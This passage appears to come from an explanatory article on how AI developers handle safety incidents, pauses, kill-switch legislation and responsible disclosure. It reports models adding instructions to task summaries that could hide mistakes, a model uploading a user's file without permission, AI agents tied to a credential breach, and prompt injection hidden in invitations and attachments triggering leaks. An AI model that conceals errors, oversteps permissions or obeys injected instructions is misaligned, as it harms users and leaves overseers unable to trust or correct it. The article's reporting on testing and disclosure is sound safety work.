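The tests OpenAI ran during the second pause provide more direct evidence that testing is useful, because they revealed flaws the company could fix before training resumed. They can't show how many flaws remain, but if METR and Redwood separately attacked the same version of the environment, the overlap between their findings and OpenAI's would give a rough estimate. A period without reported incidents after the restart would be harder to interpret unless OpenAI also published how many runs took place in that time.

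The length of a pause is a poor measure of its quality. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, arguing that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars instead of waiting for a fixed period. The article adds that there is no assurance they will. If a developer published its restart criteria before testing, outsiders could at least check whether it had met them.

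### What the law might require

A law could require a developer to report an incident, find its root cause, fix the problem, or prove that the fix works. These duties are separate, so a company could report an incident on time without knowing why it happened, or install a fix that nobody outside the company tests.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, deals mainly with containment. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the bill would require developers to maintain a working way to switch off, slow down or suspend their models. This would help on the first day of an incident, but it doesn't specify what evidence a company needs before it turns the model back on.

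Road safety regulation is a stronger model. Waymo had to file a recall report describing the fault and the remedy, and the regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. An AI regulator with similar powers could ask a developer which variants it had tested, how many runs it had done and which failures remained. The regulator would also need staff who could run some of the tests themselves.

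Developers' policies can go further than a duty to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigation, mitigation and external reporting as parts of the company's response to critical safety incidents. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and it also judges its own compliance.

### Warning others without publishing the attack

Other developers can often act on a warning with very little detail. OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after it announced the Hugging Face break-in, but the announcement alone prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

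In September, OpenAI introduced a scheme to make such warnings faster and more systematic. Any employee can flag possible misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and each case then gets a review suited to its complexity. Rai reports that OpenAI plans to disclose some incidents before it has finished investigating or fixing them, if that would help others understand a new risk. When a serious incident affects third parties, security, legal and responsible-disclosure requirements take priority.

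OpenAI disclosed six more incidents that week. In one, models in training added instructions to their task summaries that could conceal mistakes. In another, a model uploaded a user's file to the internet without permission so that it would have a page to cite. Other developers could use these descriptions to write tests for either behaviour, while an attacker would get little help from them. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

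People directly affected need more detail, and they may have evidence the developer lacks. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation and had seen the name of OpenAI's package service in its records. The exchange helped the two companies establish that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

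A working attack calls for more caution. In software security, people who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers first, give them time to release a fix, and then publish the details. OpenAI reported the first flaw in its package service to the vendor, JFrog, on 6 July, and later helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and check the patches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called for companies to also share validated findings, fixes and practical guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

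A fix doesn't protect users until it reaches them. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The underlying error had already disappeared from Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security problem, but updated versions came out only after OpenAI reported the flaw.

Failures of AI models are harder to disclose in this way, because one prompt injection may work on several companies' products and no single maintainer can fix them all. If the mail assistant's developer published the exact hidden instruction as soon as its own filter was ready, the developer would put users of other assistants at risk. It could instead warn the public that instructions in invitations and attachments can trigger leaks, and share the working examples privately with other developers, but it should keep its held-out variants to itself.
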